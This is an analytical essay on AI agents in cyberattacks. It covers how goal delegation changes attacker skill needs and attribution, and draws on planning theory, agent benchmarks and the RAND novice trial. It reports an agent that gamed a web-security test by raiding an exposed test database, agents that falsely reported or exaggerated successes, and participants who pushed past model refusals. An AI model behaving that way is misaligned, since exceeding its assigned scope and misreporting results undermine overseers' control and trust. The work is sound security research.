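# How delegating goals rather than commands to AI agents changes what attackers can do

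## What changes when an attacker states a goal instead of giving commands

Until recently, a cyberattacker had to work out each step of an attack and then either type it or write a program to perform it, and the program could do only what its author had foreseen. An AI agent is a model that chooses actions, carries them out with tools and reacts to the results, so an attacker can give it a goal and leave the steps to it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to do most of the work in an espionage campaign.

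Two claims about this change need testing. The first is that giving an agent a goal instead of commands lowers the expertise an attack requires. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI agents in cyberattacks, states that agents let people with limited skills and resources carry out complex attacks. A later survey, *LLM agents security duality* (2026), makes the same point, describing a lower "operational threshold". The second claim is that such an attack is harder to trace to a person or a state, because software made the choices that investigators would otherwise treat as the attacker's own.

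Both claims are plausible, but neither follows from the fact that agents are good at hacking. As part of their evidence for falling costs, Xu and colleagues cite RapidPen, a tool that got command-line access to its target within 200 to 400 seconds, for 30 to 60 US cents a run, with a 60% success rate. Those figures don't measure how well a beginner would do with the tool, or whether the same beginner would do any worse by asking the same model for advice one step at a time.

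### Agents and harnesses

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. It can explain how to rename a file, but to rename one it needs a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a control loop. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) lists four necessary parts. A loop alternates reasoning, action and observation; without it, the system answers once and stops. A tool interface lets the model read and change things outside itself. Context management selects what the model sees at each turn, since old outputs accumulate and crowd out useful ones. Control mechanisms, such as limits and independent checks, are there partly to catch false reports of success from the model.

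*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, expresses the same idea as agent = (m, h), where m is the model and h is the harness. The harness determines what the model sees, how its actions take effect and when the run ends. This matters for measurement because the AI used in an attack can improve through a change to either part alone.

An attacker can hand an agent a goal because the agent works in a loop, revising its next action based on the last result. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes an agent that can continue, ask for information, check its progress or stop at each turn. Earlier attack automation mostly ran fixed workflows, according to *LLM agents security duality*, and a person had to rewrite the rules to adapt them.

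### Four levels of instruction

A command names the step to carry out. Goal delegation means stating an outcome and leaving an agent to choose the steps. Many instructions fall between a single keystroke and a broad goal, but four levels are enough to work with. Suppose an office manager has customers who have not paid their bills.

| Level | Instruction | What the manager must still know |
|---|---|---|
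| Exact command | "In the invoice sheet, keep only the rows with a due date before 1 November." | Where the data is, which operation to apply, what it will do and what comes next |
| Named subtask | "List the invoices that are more than 30 days overdue." | That a list is the right next piece of work, and what to do with it |
| Defined goal | "By Friday, every customer more than 30 days late should have had a polite reminder with the correct amount." | What would count as done, and how to check it |
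| Vague goal | "Sort out our late payers." | That there is a problem, and whether the agent's answer to it is acceptable |

When a manager gives an agent a defined goal instead of a named subtask, the agent takes over the planning. A manager who asks for the list still has to know that reminders come next, but one who states the goal doesn't need to have heard of a mail merge.

A goal is underspecified if several different courses of action or outcomes would satisfy it. The defined goal leaves the course of action open, since either one email to everybody or forty phone calls would meet it. The vague goal also leaves the outcome open. Reminders would satisfy it, but so might payment plans, a debt collector or writing the money off.

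Researchers distinguished between delegating goals and delegating commands long before language models. Falcone and Castelfranchi's 1999 paper, *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, contrasted "close" delegation, where the task is completely specified, with "open" delegation, where the person may specify only a result. Delegating a result always means delegating at least one action that produces it, but the person may not know which one. One reason the paper gives for open delegation is that the person often lacks local, up-to-date knowledge of the place where the work happens. This applies even to expert attackers, who rarely know a victim's network in advance, so delegating goals could help them as much as beginners, or more.

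Falcone and Castelfranchi also saw a risk in delegating goals. The more an agent works out for itself, the more likely the result is to differ from what the person expected. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats the breadth of a request, the autonomy that comes with it and the amount of monitoring as three separate dimensions. Someone can state a broad goal and watch every action, or give narrow commands and never look at the output.

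### Which skills the person can hand over

An attack takes at least five kinds of skill. The attacker must choose a victim worth the trouble, plan steps that lead to the aim, make each step work, tell real successes from apparent ones, and turn access into money, intelligence or disruption.

An attacker who gives exact commands needs all five. One who names subtasks leaves much of the execution to the agent, and one who states a defined goal leaves it the planning as well. An attacker who states a vague goal might also leave the agent part of the choice of target and part of the profiting, though the agent might choose victims the attacker wouldn't consider worthwhile.

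Judging whether the agent succeeded can be difficult for a beginner. Falcone and Castelfranchi list four options for who checks a delegated task: the person, the agent, a third party, or nobody. An expert can use any of these, but a beginner who cannot read the output has to trust the agent's own report. False reports of success are common enough that Macedo treats them as a main reason to have a harness. Some results are easy to check. A beginner can see whether a website has gone offline, but may not know whether a stolen archive contains anything of value.

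*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that, to make money, attackers have long relied on generic methods such as ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, because tailoring the attack to each victim cost too much. An agent that can read a victim's documents and work out what is valuable may cut that cost. This is an argument about what agents make possible, and it concerns scale at least as much as skill, because a criminal who already knew how to exploit one victim's secrets could do so with hundreds.

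### Measuring uplift

Uplift is the gain in an attacker's success, speed or scale from having AI, compared with a stated baseline. For success the formula is:

uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI)

Suppose, hypothetically, that 12 of 100 beginners complete a task with a search engine, and 30 of 100 complete it when they also have an AI model. The uplift is 18 percentage points. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) instead defines "efficacy uplift" as a ratio, which would be 2.5 in this example. A ratio can make a small gain look large when the baseline is low. For example, a rise from 1% to 3% triples the success rate but adds only two percentage points.

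Someone has to decide what counts as success. Many studies use capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which a participant proves success by retrieving a hidden string of characters. These are easy to score, but they test mainly planning and execution, because the designer has already chosen the target and defined success, and nobody has to make money from the attack.

The baseline needs as much care. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects to the word "uplift" because it presupposes an improvement, when AI access may change nothing or make people perform worse. It also documents how loosely organisations use the term. RAND, an American research institute, counts any increase in human performance from AI access, while OpenAI has used the word for differences between versions of a model. The guidelines recommend stating who took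 part, what access they had, what they were compared with, which outcome changed and over what period. The claim that agents give novices uplift is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the comparison.

Speed, cost and scale need separate measures because they can change while the probability of success stays the same. Speed is the time an attempt takes. Cost is the money and labour that go into each attempt or each success. Scale is the number of attempts one person can make. Suppose an attacker succeeds 5% of the time with or without an agent, but can make 100 attempts a month with one and only two without. Uplift in the formula above is zero, but the expected number of successes per month rises from 0.1 to 5.

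Murray and colleagues built this separation into nine models of attack scenarios, each of which multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probability of success and the damage per success. In seven of the nine, estimated risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. No single factor drove the increase across scenarios, and AI did not consistently favour either low-skilled or high-skilled attackers. That last result is weak evidence against a simple version of the skill claim. Human experts supplied estimates for only one scenario, language models simulating experts supplied the rest, and the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

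### Telling delegation apart from a better model

Uplift covers everything AI contributes. The delegation effect is the part that comes from handing over a goal instead of commands, with the model held fixed:

delegation effect = P(success when an agent gets the goal) − P(success when the same model only answers questions or follows commands)

Comparing last year's chatbot with this year's agent makes it easy to mistake the effect of a better model for the effect of delegation. Suppose 10% of beginners succeed with the older model as a chatbot, 35% with the newer model as a chatbot, and 45% with the newer model as an agent. Of the 35-point gain, 25 points come from the better model and only 10 from delegation. The two changes nearly always come together, because models improve by the month and new ones usually arrive with better agent software.

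The harness also complicates the comparison, because a chatbot that answers questions typically has fewer tools than an agent. A gain may therefore come from the tools and have little to do with how the person phrased the request. The cleanest test would give both groups the same model, harness and tools, and vary only the instruction. *MedicalHarness* uses similar controls to compare harnesses. It fixes the model version, tasks, time limit and random seeds, then divides the variation in scores among the model, the harness, the interaction between them and chance differences between runs.

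Harness effects can be large. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared public scores on SWE-bench Verified, an older test of software repair. Scores for one model varied by 19.4 percentage points across harnesses, while scores for Claude models in one harness varied by 22.8. The benefit of a more elaborate harness also depended on the model and the task. On software repair, the elaborate OpenHands harness beat a minimal one by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.47 with a stronger model. On more open-ended programming tasks the pattern reversed, and only the more capable models made good use of a complex harness. A delegation effect measured with one model on one kind of task may well not hold for other models or tasks.

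Even isolating the effect of delegation would not settle the claim about skill, which is about who gains. Suppose delegation raised beginners' success rate from 5% to 25% and experts' from 50% to 70%. Attackers would need less skill for a given chance of success, but experts would still be 45 points ahead of beginners. A study that tested only beginners would miss that lead.

### Machine, operator, sponsor

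Attribution means establishing which machine, person or sponsor is behind an attack. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* separates these levels with an invented case. An attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group, is controlling Karen's computer from Greece. The head of the group recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence, who complained about activity at a Defense Department site in San Francisco, but neither man mentioned hacking.

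Technical records can lead investigators to Karen's computer and perhaps to George's, but they don't prove that George, the operator, pressed the keys. Whether the intelligence officer or the Russian state was the sponsor is partly a legal and political judgement. It would be hard to make even without AI because, as *Honing Cyber Attribution* notes, states can already hide their role by delegating operations to outsiders.

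The attribution claim is strongest at the operator level, where investigators rely on tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), the habits by which they recognise an attacker. The American non-profit MITRE maintains the standard catalogue, ATT&CK. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes a tactic as the "why" of an action, such as keeping access to a network, a technique as the "how", and a procedure as the specific way a particular attacker did it. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version of the catalogue tracks 182 groups and lists 15 tactics and 227 techniques for business networks. That version also includes an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

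An attacker who gives commands chooses the techniques and procedures, while one who states a goal supplies little more than the "why" and leaves the rest to the model and its harness. Two strangers using the same agent might therefore leave similar traces. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* predicts that agents will vary their methods significantly, so one person might also leave different traces from one week to the next. Either effect would make the habits seen in an attack weaker evidence of who was behind it.

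How much this would hinder investigators depends on how much they relied on attackers' habits. Strom and colleagues already advised against attributing activity from techniques alone, because many groups share them. An agent that runs on a company's servers can also leave behind a customer account and a request in the attacker's own words, which a hand-typed attack does not.

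## How planning systems and program synthesisers act on incomplete goals

Software has turned stated goals into sequences of actions since about 1970. Automated planning searches for actions that reach a goal, and program synthesis searches for a program that fits a description of what it should do. Researchers in both fields had to deal with incomplete goals and descriptions, and their theory helps predict when an agent will handle an attacker's loose instruction and when it will go wrong.

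### Planning from a set of facts

Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, described a problem solver that searches for a sequence of operators, or actions, leading from an initial model of the world to one in which a goal formula is provably true. Most later planning research builds on a simplified version. A state is a set of facts, and any fact outside the set counts as false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. An action *a* can follow a state *s* if all its preconditions are in *s*, and the new state is:

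s′ = (s − deleted facts) ∪ added facts

Suppose the office manager with the late payers wants a reminder to reach one customer. The action "send reminder" has two preconditions, "address known" and "amount checked". The address is on file but nobody has checked the amount, so the planner puts "check amount" before "send reminder". The manager never mentioned this step, but the planner found it by matching the unmet precondition of "send reminder" to the effect of "check amount".

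A goal in this scheme is also a set of facts, usually a small one, and any state that contains those facts satisfies it. If a world has 20 facts that can each be true or false, and the goal specifies two of them, then 2¹⁸ = 262,144 different states satisfy it, though some may be unreachable. A classical planner doesn't account for unstated preferences, so it treats a plan that sends the reminder and wipes the invoice sheet as equal to one that leaves the sheet alone, unless the manager adds "sheet intact" to the goal or attaches a penalty to wiping it.

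The planner also has only the information somebody has written down, so a person must list every action with its preconditions and effects and describe the starting state completely. That may be feasible for a warehouse robot, but an attacker facing an unfamiliar network can't do it.

### Storing an expert's methods

Hierarchical task networks add the designer's know-how to this scheme as methods, each of which breaks a task into smaller tasks. The planner applies these methods until only basic actions are left. Nau, in *Lecture slides for Automated Planning*, gives the example of a trip from the University of Maryland to a laboratory in Toulouse. One method splits a long journey into buying a ticket, getting to the airport, flying, and getting from the other airport to the laboratory. Another method, for short distances, is to get a taxi, ride in it and pay the driver. If a method fails,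 the planner backtracks and tries another.

A traveller who uses such a planner needs to know only the destination, because an expert has already worked out how to travel. The tutorial *Task Decomposition (HTN) Planning* points out that the designer supplies the methods, which can be seen as a record of what users intend, and that most planners in practical use work this way. This is an early case of software letting a beginner use an expert's procedure. The planner is limited to the methods in its library, so if none covers missed connections, it cannot help a traveller who misses one.

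Security researchers began using planning to automate penetration testing, in which an organisation pays specialists to break into its network and report the weaknesses. In a simulated test, the facts are which machines the tester controls and what the tester knows about the others, the actions are the tester's possible moves, and the goal is to control a particular machine. The starting state is hard to specify because real testers begin knowing almost nothing about the network and learn as they go. Some planners can represent this uncertainty, but they need far more computation than planners that don't.

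MITRE's CALDERA is a widely used tool that imitates an intruder so that a network's owner can test its defences. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) report in *Incalmo* that it has a library of over 1,000 actions and several strategies for choosing among them without a language model. When they ran it on ten test networks, it made little progress and frequently attacked the machine it was running on, which a human tester would know to leave alone without being told.

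### Several programs for one example

Program synthesis is the search for a program that meets a specification. The specification can be a logical formula, but ordinary users find it easier to give examples. In FlashFill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013, the user types the result they want for a row or two, and the software looks for a program that produces those results and runs it on the rest of the column.

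Suppose the user has a column of names and types "G. Hopper" next to "Grace Hopper". At least four programs fit.

| Program | Grace Hopper | Mary Ann Evans | Ludwig van Beethoven |
|---|---|---|---|
| First initial, then the last word | G. Hopper | M. Evans | L. Beethoven |
| First initial, then the second word | G. Hopper | M. Ann | L. van |
| First initial, then everything after the first space | G. Hopper | M. Ann Evans | L. van Beethoven |
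| Always print "G. Hopper" | G. Hopper | G. Hopper | G. Hopper |

A second example, "A. Turing" for "Alan Turing", rules out only the last program. The other three give the same output for every two-word name, so more two-word examples would not distinguish them.

The synthesiser therefore scores each program that fits the examples and runs the one with the highest score. Designers usually give higher scores to short programs, and to programs that copy text from the input rather than print fixed text. They can also adjust the scores using tasks that people have done before. A sensible ranking would probably put the first program in the table on top, which works for Mary Ann Evans but not for Beethoven. A user who wants both "M. Evans" and "L. van Beethoven" needs a program that isn't in the table, and has to supply an example that shows the difference.

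A ranking relies on a guess about what most users want. A user who wants something unusual gets the wrong result, and may not notice if the error is in row 800.

### What a language model adds

A language model makes the same sort of bet over a much wider range of requests. Its training text contains a huge number of instructions, along with evidence of what people meant by them. In the language of probability, the task is to weigh each possible intention by how common it is and by how likely someone with that intention would be to use these words:

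P(intention | words) ∝ P(words | intention) × P(intention)

This describes what a good guess has to take into account, though models don't calculate it explicitly. A model can infer that "sort out our late payers" does not mean deleting them from the customer list, whereas a classical planner could not infer this without an explicit rule.

For *Ambig-SWE*, a study of coding agents, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 real reports of software faults and had a model shorten each one, removing the important details. One report concerned how a program should interpret two-digit years, and the short version left out the rule. To guess the rule, the model Qwen 3 Coder recalled published internet standards and assumed that the existing cut-off year was wrong. It explored little of the code, but its fix was correct. The reports are public, however, and the researchers name leaked training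 data as one possible reason why some models did well without the details.

Models can also make confident but wrong guesses. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from well-specified tasks in several ways, such as deleting a detail or replacing it with a vague phrase like "the file". The vague phrases could be particularly damaging because agents often settled on an incorrect reading and carried on, whereas a missing detail may be easier to notice.

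### Missing procedure, facts and preferences

An incomplete instruction can lack procedure, facts or preferences. An agent can use training or a stored method to supply missing procedure, such as how to put each customer's name and debt into a standard letter. It could find out missing facts, such as which customers paid yesterday. Only the person can settle missing preferences, such as whether recovering £200 is worth annoying a customer of twenty years.

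The boundaries between procedure, facts and preferences depend on the circumstances. An agent cannot discover a fact in bank records it has no access to, and it may be able to infer a preference from the manager's past letters. Still, the division suggests that delegation should help a beginner most with procedure, which makes up much of an expert attacker's training and which agents ought to supply best. Experts and beginners both start without the facts about a particular victim. Having preferences takes no technical training, although beginners may not realise that they will have to make a choice.

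Most tests of this reasoning use ordinary software work. When the instruction states every requirement but leaves the steps open, current agents usually succeed, even on long jobs. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real freelance jobs, each worth at least $4,000 to the freelancer. Given the complete requirements, GPT-5.6 Luna passed every acceptance test on 75% of the tasks and GLM-5.3 Flash on 71%, and neither is its developer's strongest model.

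### Facts that agents could have found

Missing facts cause much more trouble in practice than in theory. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, examined 100 records of people working with coding agents and found that 56% of first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. Agents could have inferred 52% of the useful later additions from the project.

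The researchers then built 64 tasks in which the simulated user does not know part of what the job requires, but the project files or test runs reveal it. In their running example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out and the owner asks for a feature that retries the payment. The payment records show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation got lost. An agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge customers twice.

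Eight frontier models completed between 61% and 83% of the tasks when the instruction stated everything. With the partial instruction, their success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.6-Sol dropped from 64% to 11%, then rose to 30% when the simulated user described what had gone wrong and the agent tried again, up to four attempts in all. Making the agent write a plan first lowered the success rate in two of the three models tested that way and left it unchanged in the third.

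In most cases, the agent had the evidence available but failed to use it. Liu and colleagues read 100 failed attempts. In 25, the agent made up a rule even though the project documented a different one. In 21, the agent's own test run showed the problem, but the agent never fixed it. Agents can find missing facts, but these results suggest that they can't be relied on to do so.

The study also comes close to measuring the effect of delegation. Each model worked with the same tools and the same partial instruction under two sets of standing orders, one telling it to treat the instruction as the complete specification and the other to treat it as evidence of what the user needed. Under the second set, the frontier models satisfied 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on the first attempt. Letting an agent go beyond the literal instruction helped considerably, at least in software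 work, but most tasks remained unfinished.

### Preferences and the habit of not asking

An agent has to ask about a real preference. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice when they should ask. Each of its 300 tasks had three to five deliberate gaps. One database question, for example, asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick" in seconds. The agent could use a tool to question a simulated person who knew the answers. Models that solved 75% to 89% of tasks with full information solved only 4% to 24% when they had to judge for themselves when to ask.

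Pu and colleagues and Li and colleagues ran similar comparisons, giving agents incomplete instructions with and without a chance to ask.

| Study and model | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed | Complete instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Li and colleagues, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Pu and colleagues, tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 100% |
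| Trinh and colleagues, database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% or less | 39% | 91% |
| Trinh and colleagues, software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% or less | 9% | 69% |

The researchers chose tasks in ways that enlarge these gaps. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if agents almost never solved it without asking. Pu and colleagues chose tool-use tasks that all three of their reference models could solve when complete, then selected the incomplete versions so that half were ones agents always failed. The first column therefore can't show how often vague instructions fail in everyday use. The difference between the second and third columns is more informative, because the agents still fell short when a person with the answers was available.

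AI agents act on incomplete goals partly because they rarely ask for the missing information. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that, without explicit prompting, models almost never asked the user questions, even when the instruction was severely incomplete. Qwen 3 Coder asked none under any of three increasingly insistent prompts. Requiring models to ask questions raised success rates by as much as 74% over working without them. Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked about what they couldn't find, so they needed fewer questions than other models to get about as much information.

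Many gaps appear only once work has begun, so a more careful first instruction would not remove the need for questions. A user who leaves after stating the goal will miss most of the questions that matter. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 11% of the gaps when it had to ask its questions from the task description alone, compared with 61% when it could also access the database.

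Except in the work of Liu and colleagues, these simulated users hold the full specification and answer correctly. A beginner attacker can say what outcome they want, but may not understand a technical question well enough to answer it. Liu and colleagues' user, who learns of a problem only from its consequences, is the closer match, although an attacker may not even see the consequences if they happen inside somebody else's network.

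### Opportunists and people with one target

Each of the benchmarks above scores an agent against one exact result, but many criminals would accept a range of results. If an opportunist would be satisfied with any victim who pays, that person loses nothing when an agent misreads the instruction and targets a different company. Misreading should therefore be less of a problem for an opportunist than for someone who wants one document from one ministry.

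Suppose an agent succeeds half the time at the task as it understands it. It interprets the task exactly as a precise client intended 20% of the time, and in a way an opportunist would accept 80% of the time. The precise client then succeeds in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of attempts and the opportunist in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%.

Some of the software results suggest the same thing. Pu and colleagues set aside cases in which removing a detail created a different valid task. For example, if a request for users aged 18 to 34 loses the age range, the agent lists all users, which correctly answers a different question. That result fails someone who wanted the age group but would satisfy someone who wanted any list of users. In one set of office tasks, this happened in 18 of 233 cases, or about 8%. But in 146 of the 233, the agent failed every time without completing such an alternative task, so accepting alternative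 results would not have rescued most attempts.

On the tasks of Liu and colleagues, giving GPT-5.6-Sol the partial instruction instead of the full one cut its rate of complete success by 83% in relative terms, but cut the average share of requirements it met by only 45%, from 89% to 49%. A client who would accept incomplete work therefore loses less. It is uncertain whether this applies to crime, since a partly completed intrusion may be worth nothing to the attacker.

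The most direct test is *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, for which the security companies Wiz Research and Irregular built ten websites, each with a weakness modelled on a real incident, and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on them. When told which site to attack, the agents solved nine of the ten challenges. When given the domain that hosted all the sites and asked to find weaknesses anywhere in it, which is roughly what an opportunistic attacker would ask, they solved fewer, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped from site to site, tested superficially and seldom followed a promising lead to the end.

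A broad goal therefore raises costs even for an attacker who doesn't mind which victim the agent finds, but in this test each success in the broad condition still cost only $1 to $10 in model use. Wiz Research and Irregular argue that cost per success is the right measure for attackers who can try many systems, retry without consequences and need to succeed only occasionally. An opportunist fits that description. An attacker with a single well-defended target may get few retries, and can't make up for a failure by moving on to the next company.

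The test probably overstates how well an opportunistic attacker would do, though. Every site had a weakness, while an attacker searching the internet would also spend money on sites where an agent could find none. The cost figures exclude building the agent and paying anyone to supervise it. The tests were also capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hidden string confirms success. Without one, the agents reported false findings, exaggerated minor ones and had difficulty telling valuable access from noise, so a beginner willing to attack any site would still need to recognise when an attack had worked.

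After running out of ideas for its assigned website, one agent in the test explored the test system itself, found a database that the researchers had exposed by mistake, and took the hidden string from there. This satisfied the goal as stated, because the goal left open how the agent should get the string. The researchers treated this as cheating and fixed the fault, but they also said that a real attacker would not object to using the same method.

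Adding detail to an instruction can backfire too. While investigating a real incident, Wiz researchers gave an agent three leads from an initial search. The agent treated the leads as the limits of the job, pursued them for about an hour with some 500 tool calls, and found nothing. A human investigator then ran a wider search and found the cause in about five minutes. An expert might have recognised the dead end and redirected the agent, but a beginner would have had little reason to.

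### Ten steps in a row

An attack usually requires several steps to succeed in sequence, so small differences in the reliability of each step compound. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, all of them succeed with probability *pⁿ*. The figures below are illustrative, not measured, and assume a chain of ten steps.

| Who performs the steps | Calculation | Chance that all ten succeed |
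|---|---|---|
| A tool or person at 70% per step | 0.70¹⁰ | about 3% |
| An agent at 95% per step | 0.95¹⁰ | about 60% |
| An agent at 95% for nine steps, a beginner at 20% for one | 0.95⁹ × 0.20 | about 13% |

Raising an agent's success rate from 70% to 95% per step multiplies the chance of finishing the chain by about 20. Leaving one hard step to a beginner removes most of that gain. Even a perfect agent could not then raise the total above 20%, but replacing the beginner with an expert who succeeds 90% of the time would raise it to about 57%. Expertise can therefore become more valuable as agents improve, provided that at least one step still depends on it. If an agent takes over the last such step, most of the expert's advantage disappears.

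The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so that each step's chance of success does not depend on what happened before. In real attacks, earlier events can raise or lower that chance.

Variation between targets raises the chance of completing a long chain of steps. Suppose half the targets are easy, with 90% success per step, and half are hard, with 50%. The average is still 70%, but the chance of completing ten steps on a randomly chosen target is about 17%, compared with 3% if every target had a 70% rate. Nearly all the successes come from the easy targets. Retries also help. If an agent gets a second, equally good try at every step, 70% success per step becomes 91%, and the chance of completing all ten steps rises from 3% to 39%. This works only if the agent can tell that the first try failed, which false reports of success make harder.

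Other dependencies between steps lower the odds of success. An unnoticed error at step two may leave every later step working from bad information. Singer and colleagues observed such cascades in network tests, where an agent that failed at one task lost access to a machine and also never learned what lay beyond it. Defenders add another dependency, because a step that raises an alarm makes all the remaining steps harder.

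### Letting a model plan in larger steps

The main experiment by Singer and colleagues shows how much the reliability of individual steps can matter. They built 40 test networks of 22 to 50 machines and compared two systems using the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. In one, the model issued its own detailed commands. In the other, called Incalmo, the model chose from five high-level tasks, which separate software written by the researchers carried out. Incalmo obtained at least one important asset in 37 of the 40 networks, while the other system did so in 3.

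That definition of success was generous, since obtaining one asset in one of five trials was enough. Incalmo still succeeded in all five trials on 28 networks, but it obtained every important asset on only 9. Successful runs took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model use. The networks had no defenders and contained only known types of weakness.

The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. When they took away the high-level tasks and left only 19 smaller predefined actions, none of ten models succeeded on any of ten networks. In another trial, they kept the high-level tasks but had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carry out all of them instead of the specialised software, and it failed on all three networks tested. When the model took over only one kind of task, it could succeed on all three, depending on the task. The choice of planning model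 made less difference, and small models with Incalmo generally outperformed large ones without it.

The person stated a goal in both conditions, which differed in how high-level the model's instructions to its tools were, so this does not measure the effect of a person delegating goals rather than commands. The design resembles a hierarchical task network, with a language model choosing the tasks and stored procedures carrying them out. With models of that generation, much of the skill was in those procedures, which security experts had written in advance.

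The researchers released the software publicly, so someone without that expertise could in principle use it, as Nau's traveller uses a borrowed method to get to Toulouse. But the researchers ran all the trials themselves and didn't test whether a beginner could set up the system, choose a sensible target or recognise a worthwhile result.

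## Trials of people with chatbots and tests of agents working alone

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned a trial from RAND to find out how beginners fare when they use AI. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) published the results in May as *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*.

### 157 people and three attack chains

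The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, from novices to people with technical skills. Half were randomly assigned to work with AI and half without it, so differences in talent and motivation should have roughly evened out between the groups. The participants worked on three attack chains, each a sequence of linked challenges that makes up a complete operation. The challenges covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

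AI made little measurable difference to how many participants completed a whole chain. Nearly all of them failed the harder chains, with or without it. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI, by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. But the trial's estimates of AI's effect on completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly explain gaps of that size.

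Dividing a sample of 157 people by skill leaves small groups. Suppose there were two skill levels, each with about 40 people with AI and 40 without, and that 50% of novices finished with AI and 32% without. The 95% confidence interval for that 18-point gain would run from about −3 to 39 points. If the technical participants' gain were equally uncertain, the 13-point difference between the two gains would have a margin of error of about 30 points. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that novices gain more than skilled people. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026), however, reports that elite teams gained most at a Hack The Box competition.

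The results on speed are even harder to interpret. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither ratio was statistically significant. The ratios also cover only people who finished. AI may change who finishes, so the finishers in each group may not be comparable even though the full groups were randomised. If AI helps some slow workers finish who would otherwise have given up, their times raise the AI group's average and make AI look less useful than it was.

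AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, and suggest that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. That would matter among would-be attackers, because many beginners presumably give up early. This early help did little to help participants finish the harder chains, where they still had to complete every later step.

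Safeguards also slowed some participants down. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer them, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The trial measured how much commercial models from 2025 helped people while their safeguards were working, and the same models might have helped more without them.

### The same challenges, given to an agent

Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) published a retest, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. They gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model use for all of them cost less than $20 in total.

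The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, and they intervened only when a process stopped responding. The trial's participants, including some with a background in security, had struggled with the harder challenges for up to eight hours while using a chatbot. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. They compare this with the position of "script kiddies", who launch attacks using programs that somebody else wrote. Script kiddies used to need a skilled programmer even to exploit a known vulnerability, but an agent can write the program on request.

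The retest shows that the instructions for these challenges didn't need to contain expertise, because the agent did both the planning and the execution. That settles only part of the skill claim, since planning and execution are two of the five skills that an attack requires, and capture-the-flag challenges like these test little else. The target systems also had no defender who might notice the intruder and respond.

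### From the retest to a real novice

The retest had no sample of novices. RAND's own researchers typed the prompts, watched the agent and decided when a process had hung. A novice would have to install the software, describe the goal well enough, and leave the agent alone while it was making progress. The chance of success is then roughly:

P(novice succeeds) = P(software works) × P(goal is adequate) × P(agent succeeds)

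where each probability assumes that the earlier steps went well. Suppose 70% of novices got the agent running, 90% of those gave it an adequate goal, and it then succeeded 95% of the time. About 60% of novices would succeed. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that RAND's conclusion doesn't depend on every novice being competent. Even heavy losses at the start would leave a success rate far above the one in the trial, where almost nobody finished the harder chains.

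The time and cost figures deserve a little more caution because one model in the retest used progress that a different model had left on the target. There is also some direct evidence on novices using agents. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner (2026) followed an undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an agent framework to attempt benchmarks from a national security competition. A study of one student can show what the obstacles are like, but not how often novices overcome them.

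A bigger difficulty is that the two studies don't show how much of the large improvement in results came from delegation, because the model, the interface and the operator all changed at once. RAND's participants used models from 2025 through a chat window, while the retest used models from 2026 in an agent.

### The missing half of the experiment

An experiment with four groups of novices could separate the effect of the model from that of delegation.

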